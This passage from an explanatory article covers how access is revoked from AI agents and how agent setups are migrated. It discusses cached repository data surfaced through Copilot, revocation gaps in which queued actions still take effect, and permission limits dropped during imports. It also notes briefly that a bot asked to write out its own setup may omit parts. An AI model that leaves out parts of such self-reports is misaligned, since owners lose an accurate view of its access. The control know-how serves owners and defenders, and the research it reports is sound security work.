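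Lasso then checked which other formerly public repositories had become unavailable and searched Bing for saved pages from each. According to its report in the AI Incident Database, it extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. The data included some keys and access tokens. These figures cover what Bing had stored, not what Copilot users retrieved.

The owners had no token to revoke, because their repositories had been open to everyone and a company had copied the pages. Making a repository private kept out new visitors but did not remove the company's copy. The same applies to files Leo's agent has already read. If one of them contained a password, changing the password protects him better than asking for every copy back.

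### Work that continues after revocation

An order that an agent has already sent can go through even after every token is revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case that fits Leo's business. Suppose his agent has reserved 200 chairs and queued a message telling another program to confirm the booking. Leo then cancels the task, revokes the token and closes the agent. All three steps succeed, but the other program can still confirm the chairs because the message is already in the queue.

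Zhu and Wang propose to close this gap in stages. The system first withdraws the original authorization in a central record, which prevents the agent from passing it on. Each connected service then sets up a barrier where actions take effect and refuses later actions that depend on the old authorization. Finally, the system accounts for every message that was in transit between services. It reports success only if the evidence is complete. A service that does not respond counts as "indeterminate", so Leo would not see "access removed" just because a request had timed out.

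The researchers tested this design in 17 software scenarios, all of which ended as they had specified. In the three scenarios without a barrier, a job scheduled earlier still took effect. The barrier blocked the job in the four scenarios that had one, including a restart and an attempt by an outdated process. The tests involved no real email providers or shops, so they show that the design is consistent but not that companies would adopt it.

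Revocation can also cut off too much. If Leo's business partner has separately authorized the same assistant, removing everything connected to Leo could end the partner's access. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in the chain of permissions, so that an agent keeps working if it has another valid authorization. Zhu and Wang also allow this, but require the agent to switch explicitly to the other person's authorization so that it cannot keep using Leo's.

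Other proposals address what revoking an agent's access should do. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should invalidate credentials, stop pending automated work and trigger data deletion where the law requires it. That is much closer to what Leo thought he was doing when he deleted the app. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from permanently removing its identity and entitlements. Without the second step, a compromised agent's registration could remain, and someone could reactivate it.

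Designers could also avoid giving the agent credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes requests for the agent. Leo could then cut off the agent in one place, but he would have to trust the intermediary with access to everything.

### What a new agent can take over

Leo may want to replace his agent with a better one, and by late 2026 he could move much of his setup. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can import instructions, skills, tool settings and the last 30 days of sessions from another agent, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*. Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents* describes a similar command that lets its agent, Hermes, import setups from six others, including OpenClaw and Claude Code.

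| Part of the setup | What moves | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and standing instructions | Text, in most cases | Check for outdated or private details |
| Skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks | The whole folder | Review which tools each skill may use |
| Tool connections | The tool's address and settings | Sign in again |
| Scheduled jobs | In Hermes, jobs from some agents, initially paused | Turn off the old copy, then start the new one |
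| Limits on what the agent may do | Some of them | Recreate the rest |
| Passwords, tokens and keys | Normally nothing | Grant access afresh |

Two open formats make this possible. The first stores each skill in a folder with a file called SKILL.md. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI External Agent Migration*, notes that skill files written for Claude Code also work in Codex and Cursor once the user puts them in the right folder. The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agents describe an MCP connection in almost the same way, so a program can convert one product's settings into another's.

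Vaughan calls such moves "largely mechanical", which is fair for programmers whose settings are in files on their own computers but less true of agents that keep everything online. Grok Bot has no export button, so Hermes gives users a prompt that tells the bot to write out its own setup. The bot could leave something out, as chatbots can when they summarise their memories. Jobs triggered by an email or Slack message transfer only as notes, so the user has to rebuild them.

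Owners can easily miss the loss of limits when they switch agents. When Hermes imports a Claude Code setup, it keeps the rules about typed commands but lists those about reading files or fetching web pages as unmapped and does not carry them over. An owner who had barred the old agent from a folder of contracts would need to bar the new one too. OpenAI likewise tells people to review permissions after moving to Codex.

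MCP describes a connection but does not transfer the user's consent to it. A service issues its OAuth token to one app. *AIP* (2026) explains that each organisation needs its own authorization server and has no general way to verify another's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. Leo therefore has to approve the new agent with his email provider, even if it uses the same MCP tool as the old one.

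Copying the old token might sometimes work, since many services accept a token from whoever presents it. But the service could not then distinguish the two agents, and revoking the old one's access would also cut off the new one. Asking Leo for permission again also lets him grant less access, for example by letting the new agent read his email but not send any. This takes a few minutes per service, which could discourage people with many connections.

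Hermes makes an exception for OpenClaw. If its setup program finds OpenClaw and the user agrees to the import, it also copies supported API keys and bot tokens. This saves time, but both agents then hold the same keys. OpenClaw's copies remain valid until the user cancels the keys, which also stops Hermes from working until it gets new ones. Issuing new keys to Hermes at the start would let the user cancel OpenClaw's keys without interrupting Hermes.

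No user study appears to have measured how often people remove an agent but leave its access in place, or whether easier transfers lead people to switch providers. Researchers could give people an agent connected to test accounts, ask them to remove it completely, and check a day and a month later which tokens and scheduled jobs still worked. A randomly chosen half could get a removal screen listing every connection with a link to revoke it. Researchers should also ask participants which access they believed they had ended, because someone who knows that a token still works can go back and revoke it.
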